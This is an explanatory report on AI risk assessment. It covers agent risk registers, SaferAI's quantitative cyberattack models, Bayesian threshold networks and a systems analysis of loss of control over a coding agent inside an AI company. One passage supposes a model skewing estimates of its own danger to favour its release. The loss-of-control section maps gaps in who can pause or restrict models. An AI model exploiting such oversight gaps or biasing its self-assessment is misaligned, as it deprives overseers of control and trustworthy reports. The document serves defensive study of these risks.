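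Khoo and colleagues applied the procedure to two hypothetical agents. For an agent that researches topics on the web, the register gave 38 risks, of which 10 met the minimum scores and led to 17 safeguards. For one that builds web apps, 25 of 48 risks met the minimum scores, partly because the imagined company had set a lower minimum for likelihood. These examples show that the procedure can produce a manageable list, but Khoo and colleagues leave testing whether it contains the right risks to future work.

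The scoring step has a serious weakness because it can discard catastrophic risks. With the research agent's minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, a company would drop a catastrophic risk that scored 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood, but keep a much milder one that scored 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. The company could fix this by keeping every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems.

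Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that their framework also doesn't cover risks that arise when two or more capabilities interact. An assessor who considers one capability at a time may not notice that reading email becomes more dangerous once the agent can also make payments. Wisakanto and colleagues' index makes such combinations easier to spot, but it takes more judgement to use. A firm with only one agent, which has access to the firm's bank account, could feasibly try both.

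### Criteria for choosing

Any thorough search finds more risks than a firm can study. The firm can narrow them down by severity, reversibility, likelihood, coverage by existing rules, and whether assessing them could change a decision.

The first three can point in different directions, as some invented monthly figures for the purchasing agent show:

| Risk | Expected frequency | Cost each time | Share recovered | Expected loss | Who bears it |
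|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate payment | 2 | €3,200 | 95% | €320 | The firm |
| Overnight transfers to a fraudster | 0.01 | €400,000 | None | €4,000 | The firm |
| Wrongly rejected invoice from a small supplier | 30 | €50 | None | €1,500 | Suppliers |

An assessor who ranked the risks by frequency would put the rejected invoices first and the overnight transfers last. If she ranked them by expected loss, the overnight transfers would come first. If she counted only the firm's own losses, the rejected invoices would drop off the list. She therefore has to decide whose losses count before she calculates anything, and she can't decide that from the frequency or severity of a harm.

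Reversibility needs careful assessment because people can often undo an action without undoing its effects. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, scored its internal IT requests for severity, reversibility and how realistic it was for a person to review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets and access requests, went into the tier that an agent handles without an engineer. Dayos considered these actions fully reversible. But if the agent gives the wrong person access to a confidential folder, cancelling the access an hour later won't retrieve any files that person has copied. Similarly, a company can usually recover a duplicate payment from an honest supplier, but will struggle to recover money that a fraudster has already moved elsewhere.

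Existing rules can also make an assessment unnecessary. The EU Code is meant to work alongside other laws, and laws on discrimination and data protection existed long before it. But a law against a harm doesn't ensure that anyone will notice it, so a better test of coverage is whether somebody has both a duty to look for the harm and the information to detect it. For example, a small supplier whose invoice is returned may never learn that an agent rejected it, or that larger suppliers don't have the same problem.

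Assessors neglect the last criterion most often. Suppose the firm could cap the agent's overnight transfers at €20,000, which would cut the largest loss by 95% and cost €100 a month in extra approvals. If the monthly chance of an attack is 1%, the cap saves an average of €3,800 a month, and if the chance is only 0.1%, it still saves €380. The firm should set the cap either way, so there is no point in spending another month refining the estimate. The estimate would matter if the firm had no cap and were deciding whether to rehire a clerk for €3,000 a month to check every payment, because the clerk would be worthwhile at 1% but not at 0.1%.

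Sometimes the decision is whether to use an agent at all. IMDA points out that fixed-rule software suits some tasks better. If most of the firm's invoices arrive in a standard format and match an order exactly, ordinary software could pay those, and the firm could deny the agent access to the bank account.

### The pull of measurable risks

Assessors tend to favour risks they can measure. The purchasing agent's 90% score on forged invoices is easy to produce and report. The hours that small suppliers waste on rejected invoices don't appear in the firm's accounts, so they are likely to get less attention even if their total cost is higher.

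The official procedures can strengthen this tendency. For each of the four named risks, the EU Code requires a developer to define measurable tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. This suits cyber offence, since testers can count the security flaws a model finds. It suits loss of control less well, because whether people can stop a model also depends on its permissions, who is watching it and tendencies it may not show in a test. The Code allows developers to include such tendencies in a tier, but requires them to include only capabilities.

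Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only the risks that academic research or industry cases support, which introduces a different bias. This keeps speculation out of the register, but it also excludes any harm that has neither happened nor been studied. That is a considerable drawback for an assessment meant to come before the harm.

There is still a good case for measurement, because a regulator can check whether a developer has reached a measurable tier, while a promise to watch for "risks to society" is almost impossible to enforce. The EU Code partly accommodates both approaches. It accepts ratings in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", requires open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour, and suggests interviews and community consultations as ways to gather evidence. The firm could similarly keep the supplier problem on its list without a score and telephone ten small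 suppliers every quarter.

### Catastrophic risks or diffuse harms

The choice of criteria reflects a long-running dispute about what AI risk assessment is for. Some want it to concentrate on catastrophes, while others want it to include discrimination, lost work and other harms that are spread across many people and may be small in each case.

The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter argue for a narrow scope. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces above the text, they ask the European Commission to interpret the duties as "only applying to risks that are specific to the frontier of capabilities". They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies but worry that the AI Act's compute threshold will soon cover hundreds of models. The EU's AI Office has few technical staff, and the experts want its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. If the office had to examine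 every harm from every large model, it would have less time for the models that could do the most damage. The experts don't claim that other harms are unimportant, and the chapter leaves room for other EU laws to deal with them.

Raji and Bashir instead want the governance of agents to address racial discrimination, algorithmic injustice and the profiling of minority groups. They also name "surveillance capitalism", the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour, and "data colonialism", critics' term for extracting data from people with little power to refuse. On this view, the harms are already happening and fall mostly on people who have little say in how companies use AI, and a list that begins with weapons and cyberattacks directs attention and money away from them. Shelby and colleagues' warning that every classification favours some problems over others applies to the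 EU code, which names four risks.

Part of the disagreement is about who should assess each risk. A model's ability to help design a weapon is much the same whoever deploys it, so its developer is the obvious party to test for it. Whether an agent treats suppliers unfairly depends heavily on the deploying firm's instructions and data, which the developer never sees. This favours a narrow list of risks for developers and a broader one for deployers, which is roughly how the EU and Singapore texts differ.

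The division works less well when many firms depend on the same few models. If a model is slightly worse at reading invoices from small suppliers, thousands of firms may reject those invoices at once. Each firm would see a handful of complaints, and only the developer could correct the cause. The developer should therefore test for this kind of bias even though it isn't catastrophic and weaker models have it too. The test would need only a few hundred invoices in different layouts.

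Labour risks are harder to classify. The EU Code mentions economic security as an example but says nothing specific about jobs. IMDA discusses the loss of "tradecraft", the skills employees stop practising once agents do the work, and how that could disrupt the business. Neither approach covers the clerk who loses her job because the purchasing agent works well. A safety test cannot detect that harm, because the agent hasn't failed. Someone would have to collect employment figures, which might change decisions made by employers and governments, such as how much to spend on retraining.

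## Modelling scenarios in numbers: nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The European code of practice requires developers to estimate how likely and how severe cyber offence would be, but it doesn't prescribe a method. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published one in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses it to model nine kinds of cyberattack. The models cover attacks that people carry out with the help of AI, so they leave out accidents with a company's own agent.

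Each model produces an estimate of what one kind of attack costs its victims in a year. SaferAI makes the estimate for attackers who get no real help from AI and again for attackers who do. The increase is the uplift. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
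4. Pick indicators, such as test scores, of how capable an AI system is.
5. Estimate how each factor changes as the indicators rise.
6. Combine the estimates, with their uncertainty, into a range for yearly harm.

### Choosing the attacks

For attackers, SaferAI uses a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. It runs from amateurs with a few days and up to $1,000 to the top cyber units of leading states. Combining the levels with lists of targets and vectors (types of attack) gives about 560 possible scenarios. The researchers favoured attacks that had been common in the past, then removed unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and any in which they expected AI to make little difference. Nine remained:

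| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small and medium-sized firms | Deceptive emails, then a redirected invoice payment |
| One to three criminals | Smaller organisations with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion |
| One to three criminals | Small and medium-sized firms | Theft of logins for sale to other criminals |
| Criminal group of about ten | Banks, retailers and internet companies | Flooding a service with traffic |
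| Criminal group of about ten | Small firms | Ransomware |
| Criminal group of about ten | Large firms | Ransomware |
| Leading cyber-capable institution | Regional electricity supplier | Sabotage |
| Leading cyber-capable institution | Large electricity supplier | Sabotage |
| Top unit of a leading state | Defence contractor | Espionage |

The amateur's attack is similar to the one that threatens the firm that uses the purchasing agent. The attacker changes the bank details on a genuine invoice, and the victim pays the wrong account. In one case the researchers cite, a man redirected $470,000 this way. Their model estimates how much AI helps the attacker, but not whether an AI agent in the accounts department would be easier to fool than a clerk.

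Choosing attacks with a long history makes the estimates easier but leaves out new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a self-spreading program. Murray and colleagues think this is defensible because new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. An assessor looking further ahead couldn't rely on that argument.

### Breaking an attack into factors

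Every scenario uses the same formula:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that every step succeeds × damage per successful attack

The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 tactics, such as gaining access to a network or removing data from it. A scenario includes only the steps whose failure would stop the attack. Each step's probability is the chance that it succeeds if the previous step has, so multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that the whole attack succeeds. Some steps can be completed in several ways. If an attacker can try two independent ways in, with chances of 0.3 and 0.4, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.58.

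In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year. Each attempt has three steps, which succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, so all three succeed with a probability of 0.05. On average, 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. If each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected harm is $10 million a year.

Splitting an attack into more steps shows more clearly where AI helps and where a defence would help most, but it doesn't always make the overall estimate more accurate. An expert who estimates the chance that a spy agency gets into a network can draw on everything she knows about such break-ins. If she has to estimate five smaller steps along one route, she may leave out the route the agency would actually take. SaferAI therefore stops splitting when the choice of sub-steps would probably add more error than it removes.

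### Estimating harm without AI

Murray and colleagues give a full baseline for ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and the attackers here also steal data and threaten to release it. The researchers assume 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year, of which 6.4% succeed technically. A successful attack costs about $650,000 in recovery and $165,000 in ransom. The ransom figure is an average over all victims, assuming that 30% pay and that a typical payment is about $550,000. Rounding the damage to $0.8 million per successful attack gives an expected harm of about $102 million a year.

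These numbers rest on weak data. Criminals don't publish their failed attacks, and victims often hide the successful ones. The researchers used data from the security company Sophos to calculate an average ransom payment across firms of all sizes, and the result was about four times as high as the figure from Coveware, another security company.

To check the result, the researchers calculated that the ten groups would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If everyone in the trade, roughly 3,000 people, earned at the same rate, the total would be $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the actual total for 2024 at $813million. The match is reassuringly close, but the comparison tests only the product of several guesses. Assuming half as many attempts and twice the success rate would have given the same answer.

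A cybersecurity specialist reviewed each baseline model. SaferAI also tested whether one reviewer was paying attention by secretly replacing three of the twelve probabilities he received, and the reasons given for them, with false ones. He objected to all three, which shows that he could spot a bad estimate, but the test covered only one person and one model.

### From test scores to uplift

SaferAI then needed a measure of AI capability that it could link to the factors. The researchers considered more than twenty cybersecurity benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and rejected most, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI system for marking. They chose Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay researchers to report them.

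The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For every factor, they asked experts to imagine an AI system that can reliably solve a given task and all the easier ones but usually fails at harder ones. The experts estimated the factor's value if attackers had full access to that system. For example, they might estimate how many criminal groups would attack small firms if AI could solve the third task but not the fourth.

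This is a form of expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probability estimates from specialists. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons at a workshop to catch misunderstandings, and revise their estimates separately to reduce the pressure to agree.

Collecting estimates from experts is slow. The small-firm ransomware model has ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to supply up to 50 sets of estimates per round. Nine of the 43 specialists SaferAI invited took part, and they completed two rounds for this one model.

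For the other eight models, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a substitute. They gave it five invented professional profiles, such as a specialist who tests companies' defences by attacking them, and collected one estimate for each profile. They prompted it to analyse the benchmark task, give a range and review its answer for overconfidence. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

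Suppose that after such an exercise, the factors in the invented example change as follows:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 | × 1.5 |
| Chance that all steps succeed | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09 | × 1.8 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | × 1.1 |
| Expected yearly harm | $10 million | $35.6 million | × 3.56 |

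The number of attempts rises from 1,000 to 1,800, a factor of 1.8. The success rate also grows by a factor of 1.8 and damage by a factor of 1.1, so harm grows by a factor of about 3.56 (1.8 × 1.8 × 1.1). Harm more than triples even though no single step becomes dramatically easier. The largest change is from 0.5 to 0.6 or from 0.4 to 0.5, depending on how one measures it.

Taken separately, the three changes would add $17 million: $8 million from the extra volume, $8 million from the higher success rate and $1 million from the greater damage. Together they add $25.6 million, because the additional attacks also succeed more often and cost more. To work out each change's share of the increase, SaferAI compares the logarithms of the multipliers, which can be added because the multipliers are multiplied together. On that measure, volume and success each account for about 46% of the increase and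 damage for about 8%.

### Monte Carlo simulation

So far the example has used single numbers, but nobody knows how many attackers there are. An expert might think 100 is the most likely figure but still consider anything from 40 to 400 plausible. Monte Carlo simulation combines such ranges by repeatedly drawing random values from them.

In each run, a computer picks one value for every factor, choosing likely values more often than unlikely ones, and multiplies them. One run might combine 80 attackers, 8 attempts each, a 4% success rate and $150,000 of damage per success, which gives $3.8 million. Another might combine 250 attackers, 12 attempts each, a 7% success rate and $300,000, which gives $63 million. SaferAI did 100,000 runs for the ransomware model. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which contains 90% of the results, shows how uncertain the estimate is.

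A probability distribution sets how often the computer draws each value. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the expert's 40 and 400 are firm limits, the mean is 140, well above her best guess of 100, because the range extends much further above that guess than below it. With the other factors unchanged, the expected harm without AI would be $14 million, rather than the $10 million obtained by multiplying everyone's best guesses.

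SaferAI also takes all the values in a run from the same expert, which preserves the disagreement between experts. For example, if one expert gives each of three steps a probability of 0.8 and another gives each step 0.2, their estimates for the whole attack are 0.512 and 0.008, which average 0.26. If the computer instead chose an expert at random for each step, the average would be only 0.125, because most runs would combine one expert's high estimates with the other's low ones.

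The resulting range describes uncertainty about the average yearly harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. A 5% chance that the average exceeds $1 billion doesn't mean that harm will exceed $1 billion in one year out of twenty.

### What the nine models found

Murray and colleagues ran the models for two levels of AI capability. The first was the best available in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

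Expected harm with the AI of October 2025 was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in the scenario where an amateur commits invoice fraud. The reasons generated by the language model for this included AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about victims. Modelled total risk was significantly higher still with the hypothetical system. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The main factor behind the increase varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

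The ransomware model for small firms shows the size of the estimates. These figures come from the language model, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets:

| | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Yearly harm | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

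The most likely yearly harm nearly doubles between the two levels, mainly because attacks become more likely to succeed. But the ranges overlap almost completely, and the top of the range for 2025 is about 200 times the bottom. Comparing the $103 million figure with the $102 million baseline is misleading, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose mean is higher.

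In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated harm was lower with AI than without it. The language model's explanation was that the AI tools of the time would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. That may be partly true, but the researchers also found a flaw in the estimates: the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. For example, if the baseline is 100 attackers with a range of 40 to 400, and the estimate with AI is 110 with a range of 90 to 130, the best guess rises but the mean falls from 140 to 110. At least some of the apparent reduction therefore comes from this flaw, which may also have lowered the estimates in the other scenarios that relied on the language model.

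On the ransomware model, the nine human experts estimated a considerably larger increase in total risk than the language model did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, several differences of that size produce a much larger difference in total risk.

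Murray and colleagues say the results aren't forecasts and warn against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models can help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to deal with first. Such comparisons are reasonable within a single scenario. In the invented example, a defence that halves the chance of the first step halves the expected harm, while downtime insurance that cuts damage by a fifth cuts the expected harm by a fifth. The defence is better whether there are 100 attackers or 1,000. Comparing different scenarios is much less safe because it depends on the quantities the estimators disagreed about most. The two apparent reductions also suggest that even the direction of an effect can be wrong.

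### Factors that move together

The simulation treats some related factors as independent. If AI makes an attack more likely to succeed, more criminals will probably attempt it, but SaferAI's models don't link the number of attackers to the success rate.

This can matter even when every average is right. Suppose that in the invented example, AI is either fairly useful to attackers or very useful, with equal probability. In the first case there are 80 attackers with a success rate of 0.06, and in the second there are 160 with a rate of 0.12. The averages are still 120 and 0.09, but the expected harm is $39.6 million, compared with $35.6 million if the two factors varied independently. In the worse case it is over $63 million. Taking all the values in a run from one expert captures some of the link between the factors, since an expert who expects more attackers may also expect more success,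 but it misses the link when a single expert is unsure about both.

Adding the links is difficult. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out that five factors have ten possible pairs and ten factors have 45. Modellers would have to estimate how strongly each pair is related, usually with no data, and those guesses could add more uncertainty than they remove.

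### Tests that run out

A benchmark can't distinguish between AI systems that solve all of it. SaferAI's models would therefore give the same estimate for a system that barely solves the hardest task and for one that could do far more. The level the study treats as current is also a year old, and OpenAI has since placed Astra at its own Critical level for cybersecurity. Keeping the models useful requires harder tests and new estimates from the experts.

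The benchmarks also fit some factors poorly. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, which is central to the invoice fraud where the study found its largest uplift. For ransom negotiations, the researchers used Cybench because it includes some cryptography, but they acknowledge that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either benchmark. In such cases, the estimate depends mostly on the expert's or language model's assessment of what a system with that score could do in general.

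### Checking the predictions

There is no record of AI-assisted cyberattacks comparable to the decades of floods that insurers can use to check a flood model. Incident databases rarely note whether the attacker used AI, and a rise in successful attacks could also come from weaker defences or a change in policing. Jackson and colleagues expect the comparison with a world without AI to become harder as criminals build AI into their ordinary work.

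SaferAI has proposed some ways to test its models. Its model of ransomware attacks on small firms predicts a substantial rise in attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues think security companies could detect this rise. If a model predicted ten times as much damage and yearly losses stayed flat, that would be strong evidence against it. Murray and colleagues also want to publish predictions before controlled trials in which some participants attempt a hacking task with AI and others without it. A trial could check one or two steps of an attack, but not how many criminals will attempt it or how much a victim will lose.

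The best argument for using numbers despite the huge ranges is that numerical predictions can be shown to be wrong. Aviation regulators in the United States set a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which engineers can design to and investigators can check. Cybersecurity is a long way from having such a limit because attackers, unlike metal fatigue, adapt to defences.

### When experts disagree

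The nine experts disagreed most about quantities, and their disagreement about these grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This is unsurprising, because nobody has seen criminals use a system that solves every task. But some answers also suggest that the exercise was difficult. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave an estimate three times lower, and another gave the same value for every level of AI.

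The researchers also checked whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took their colleagues' views into account. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts seem to have adjusted for disagreement and others hardly at all. This doesn't show who was right, since the expert furthest from the average may have known something the others didn't.

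Other weaknesses could make the totals too high or too low, and nobody knows whether they cancel out. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't improve, both of which would make the estimates too high. If safeguards kept half the attackers in the invented example from getting any help, the harm with AI would be about $22.8 million, not $35.6 million. The totals could also be too low, because the experts estimated averages and may not have allowed enough for rare attacks with enormous losses, and because the nine scenarios leave out most kinds of cybercrime.

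### Bayesian networks for risk thresholds

A regulator may care less about how an attack works than about whether the danger is high enough to stop a release. Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's method with one that Jackson and several co-authors proposed earlier in 2026 to answer that question. This threshold method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. SaferAI's models are also simple Bayesian networks, but each follows one attack step by step, while the threshold method represents the wider causes that together decide whether a threat crosses a limit, including the state of defences.

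An invented network with two causes shows how it could work. The limit is $1 billion of harm in a year, similar to the damage figure in California's 2025 frontier-model law:

| AI's ability to attack | Defences | Chance that harm exceeds $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| High | Weak | 40% |
| High | Strong | 10% |
| Low | Weak | 5% |
| Low | Strong | 1% |

Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model's ability is high and a 60% chance that defences are strong. The chance of exceeding the limit is then about 12%. If a test raises the probability of high ability to 90%, the chance of exceeding the limit rises to 20%. If the rule is to pause a release when that chance is above 15%, the developer has to pause. It could then help software companies fix their weaknesses. If that raised the probability of strong defences to 90%, the risk would fall back to about 12% and the release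 could go ahead.

This approach is useful because a rule can refer to the probability of harm, which falls when defences improve. A capability threshold would have treated the model the same way before and after the repairs. But someone still has to supply the percentages in the table, and each yes-or-no cause doubles the number of rows, so ten causes would need 1,024. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers responding to new defences and defenders responding in turn.

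SaferAI's method is better for finding the step at which a defence would help most, while the network is better for deciding whether to stop. SaferAI's totals cover only part of cybercrime, so they may be closer to a minimum. Using them for a threshold would be risky because a safety limit needs a cautious upper estimate. A limit on expected harm would also have to specify how certain the regulator must be that the true figure is below it. For ransomware, the most likely yearly harm is $103 million, far below $1 billion, but the 95th percentile is $1.7 billion.

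### What the 2026 workshop left open

Jackson and colleagues' paper isn't an independent assessment of either method, since four of its eleven authors work at SaferAI and its lead author helped to devise the network. It is still fairly critical. Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on which kind of model suits which AI risk, how detailed a model should be, or how to combine test results, past incidents and expert opinion. They also find no consensus on what counts as "state of the art" risk modelling, which the EU code asks developers for.

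The workshop's participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models. Weather forecasters already combine models that make different assumptions. Two cyberattack models might produce estimates of total harm that differ by a factor of ten, but both predict that one defence would prevent more harm than another. A government could reasonably act on that shared prediction. If the models also differed on which defence was better, the government would at least know which assumption to investigate.

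Opinion was more divided on using language models as estimators. They are cheap, and few people know enough about both AI and cybersecurity to replace them. But if an AI developer used its own model to estimate that model's danger, the estimator would have the same blind spots as the system being assessed. A more capable system might also recognise that it was assessing itself and give answers that favour its release. The paper recommends more testing and human supervision. SaferAI's comparison of model estimates with those of nine people on one scenario is too small to settle whether language models are suitable, particularly as the two sets of estimates differed so much on total harm.

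It is also unclear how far the approach extends beyond cyberattacks. SaferAI hopes to apply it to all four risks named in the EU code, but uplift is measured against a baseline without AI, and loss of control has no such baseline. SaferAI does not claim that the approach works for slower social harms, such as lost jobs.

Some participants wanted developers to build the first version of each model and outside evaluators to challenge it, and the paper argues that the same organisation shouldn't both advise a developer and audit it. Participants generally preferred to update a model not only on fixed dates but also when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack. Doing so requires a list of the assumptions behind each number. If the ransomware model assumes that 30% of victims pay, for example, someone has to notice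 when the figure falls to 15%.

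## Analysing the organisation around an agent: a coding agent inside an AI company

Companies that build AI models also use them to write their own software. A coding agent inside such a company can change the code the company runs on, and in some cases the code that trains and tests the next model. Whether people can catch and undo a bad change depends partly on the model, but also on who reviews the agent's work, how quickly an alert reaches them, and who has the authority to stop the agent.

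Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed an imaginary company of this kind. They based it on documents that real developers have published, such as safety policies and risk reports, and on the laws that apply to those developers. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to the company's code, infrastructure, tests or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. An ordinary software bug counts only if it contributes to that state.

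The imaginary company already limits access to sensitive files, monitors the agent's sessions, has people review the agent's code, runs at least some agents in restricted environments and gives employees ways to report problems. The researchers wanted to know what could still go wrong despite these safeguards.

### Why the researchers didn't use step-by-step probabilities

SaferAI's cyberattack models multiply estimates for each step. But Jakub Kryś, who works at SaferAI, and his three co-authors on the study concluded that this method would not work for loss of control.

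No established catalogue breaks down the ways a company could lose control of its code into steps that someone could quantify. Such a loss could come from one disastrous action or from two years of small exceptions to the company's rules. MITRE ATT&CK, by contrast, sets out what an attacker has to do to steal data.

A catastrophic loss of control has also never happened. One could still happen, but an estimator has no past cases from which to take a starting figure. SaferAI's researchers, by contrast, could compare their ransomware estimate with the ransoms that criminals collect in a year.

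The estimate would also need a measure of what a model tends to do, as well as what it can do. A model that could damage the company's code but never does is much less dangerous than one that does so once in a thousand tasks. Carlucci and colleagues consider current tests of such tendencies too immature to provide that rate. Experts could still guess, but SaferAI's experts disagreed widely even about ordinary cybercrime, and here they would have less evidence.

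The researchers also rejected several older engineering methods. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the parts whose failure could have caused it, and an event tree works forwards from a triggering event. If people lose control gradually, there may be no trigger and no failed part. In 2023, Koessler and Schuett also wrote that these two methods might be too simplistic on their own for catastrophic risks from AI. They encouraged AI companies to try System-Theoretic Process Analysis, one of the three methods that Carlucci and colleagues chose, but this was the weakest of their three levels of endorsement.

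Safety engineers have long known of accidents in which every part worked. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. Its software had to shut down the engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. The sensors also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded, which was normal for such sensors, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. The software took the signal for a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and the software had both behaved as designed, so an engineer who estimated each part's chance of failure would have missed the problem. Leveson and Thomas also argue that failure probabilities suit parts that fail at random, and that software and people don't fail at random.

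### Looking for gaps in the plan

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is for systems that exist only as a description. Cody Fleming developed it in his 2015 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*. The analyst starts with a concept of operations, a plain-language document describing who will run the system and how. For each action that is supposed to keep the system safe, she notes the controller (the person or machine that takes the action), what the action affects, and how the controller learns whether it worked. She then looks for safety duties assigned to nobody, missing feedback, and controllers that might give conflicting orders.

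*Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) applied the method to a planned American system in which aircraft would follow computed paths through space and time. Air traffic controllers would have to keep aircraft apart and keep each one on its agreed path. Fleming and Leveson noticed that these duties could conflict, because an order to return to the path might bring one aircraft too close to another. They proposed that keeping aircraft apart should take precedence in all procedures, software and displays. An earlier hazard analysis of the same plan had listed causes such as "human error", which gives a designer very little guidance.

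AI companies don't publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one, drawing on the safety frameworks and risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, California's frontier-model law and the EU's rules. They first recorded every control action in a table and marked the controller or feedback channel as absent where the sources didn't name one. They then compared the requirements in the concept of operations with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and classed each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. Outsiders could ask a company to disclose whether it meets the requirements classed as unknown.

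The first pass produced a table of 21 rows and about 50 points on which the plan was incomplete or inconsistent. These seven rows, in simplified wording, show the pattern:

| Control action | Named controller | Stated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject changes to the code | Human code reviewer | The code, an AI reviewer's comments and test results |
| Decide capability levels, training intensity and deployment scope | Executive-level safety officer | None |
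| Allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit | Executive-level safety officer | None |
| Pause, restrict or replace a model if confidence in it drops | None | None |
| Maintain the policy on the model's access to sensitive resources | None | None |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and write quarterly summaries | None | None |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | None | The incident itself |

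The public documents are fairly detailed about day-to-day checks such as code review and monitoring. Most of the researchers' points about these checks concern whether there is enough checking, for example whether reviewers have time for all the code that agents produce. The documents contain much less about who sets policy and who coordinates the checks.

Four control actions have no one named to carry them out, and two of these are legal duties. California's law requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and to report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. A company can meet these duties without publishing who is responsible for them, but then outsiders can't check whether anyone is.

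The documents also describe restricted environments without specifying who writes the settings that determine what is blocked, or who reviews those settings after a year of exceptions. The same is true of the rules for access controls, lists of permitted commands and automatic tests for security-relevant code. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they may approve a hundred small relaxations of these rules without considering their combined effect.

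Carlucci and colleagues also report that the documents name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. The safety officer can authorise internal use before a full audit, but nobody is named as having the power to pause a model. The gap is narrower than this suggests, because the study's own table also allows the safety officer to "authorise or restrict" deployment scope when she makes scaling decisions. The documents don't specify who withdraws a model already in use when confidence in it drops, or how the evidence would reach the safety officer if that is her job.

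The firm with the purchasing agent could make the same check. It knows who may raise the payment limit, but if it tried to write down who may lower it and what report would prompt them to, it might find it had no answer to either question.

### From a loss to its causes

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) requires more detail about how a system works. The analyst starts by listing losses, which are outcomes that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. Carlucci and colleagues listed six from the company's point of view, including damage to its reputation and legal standing. They concentrated on the loss of intellectual property and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code.

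In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power station. Its engineers can't control the wind or move the nearest city, but they can control whether the station releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. The researchers found eight hazards in the AI company. One of them is that the safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy, and it leads through the analysis like this:

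| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss | The company loses control of its code or infrastructure, or loses intellectual property |
| Hazard | Safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy |
| Constraint | Safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times |
| Constraint if the hazard occurs anyway | The company must detect the mismatch, then strengthen the safeguards or limit the model to what they can cover |
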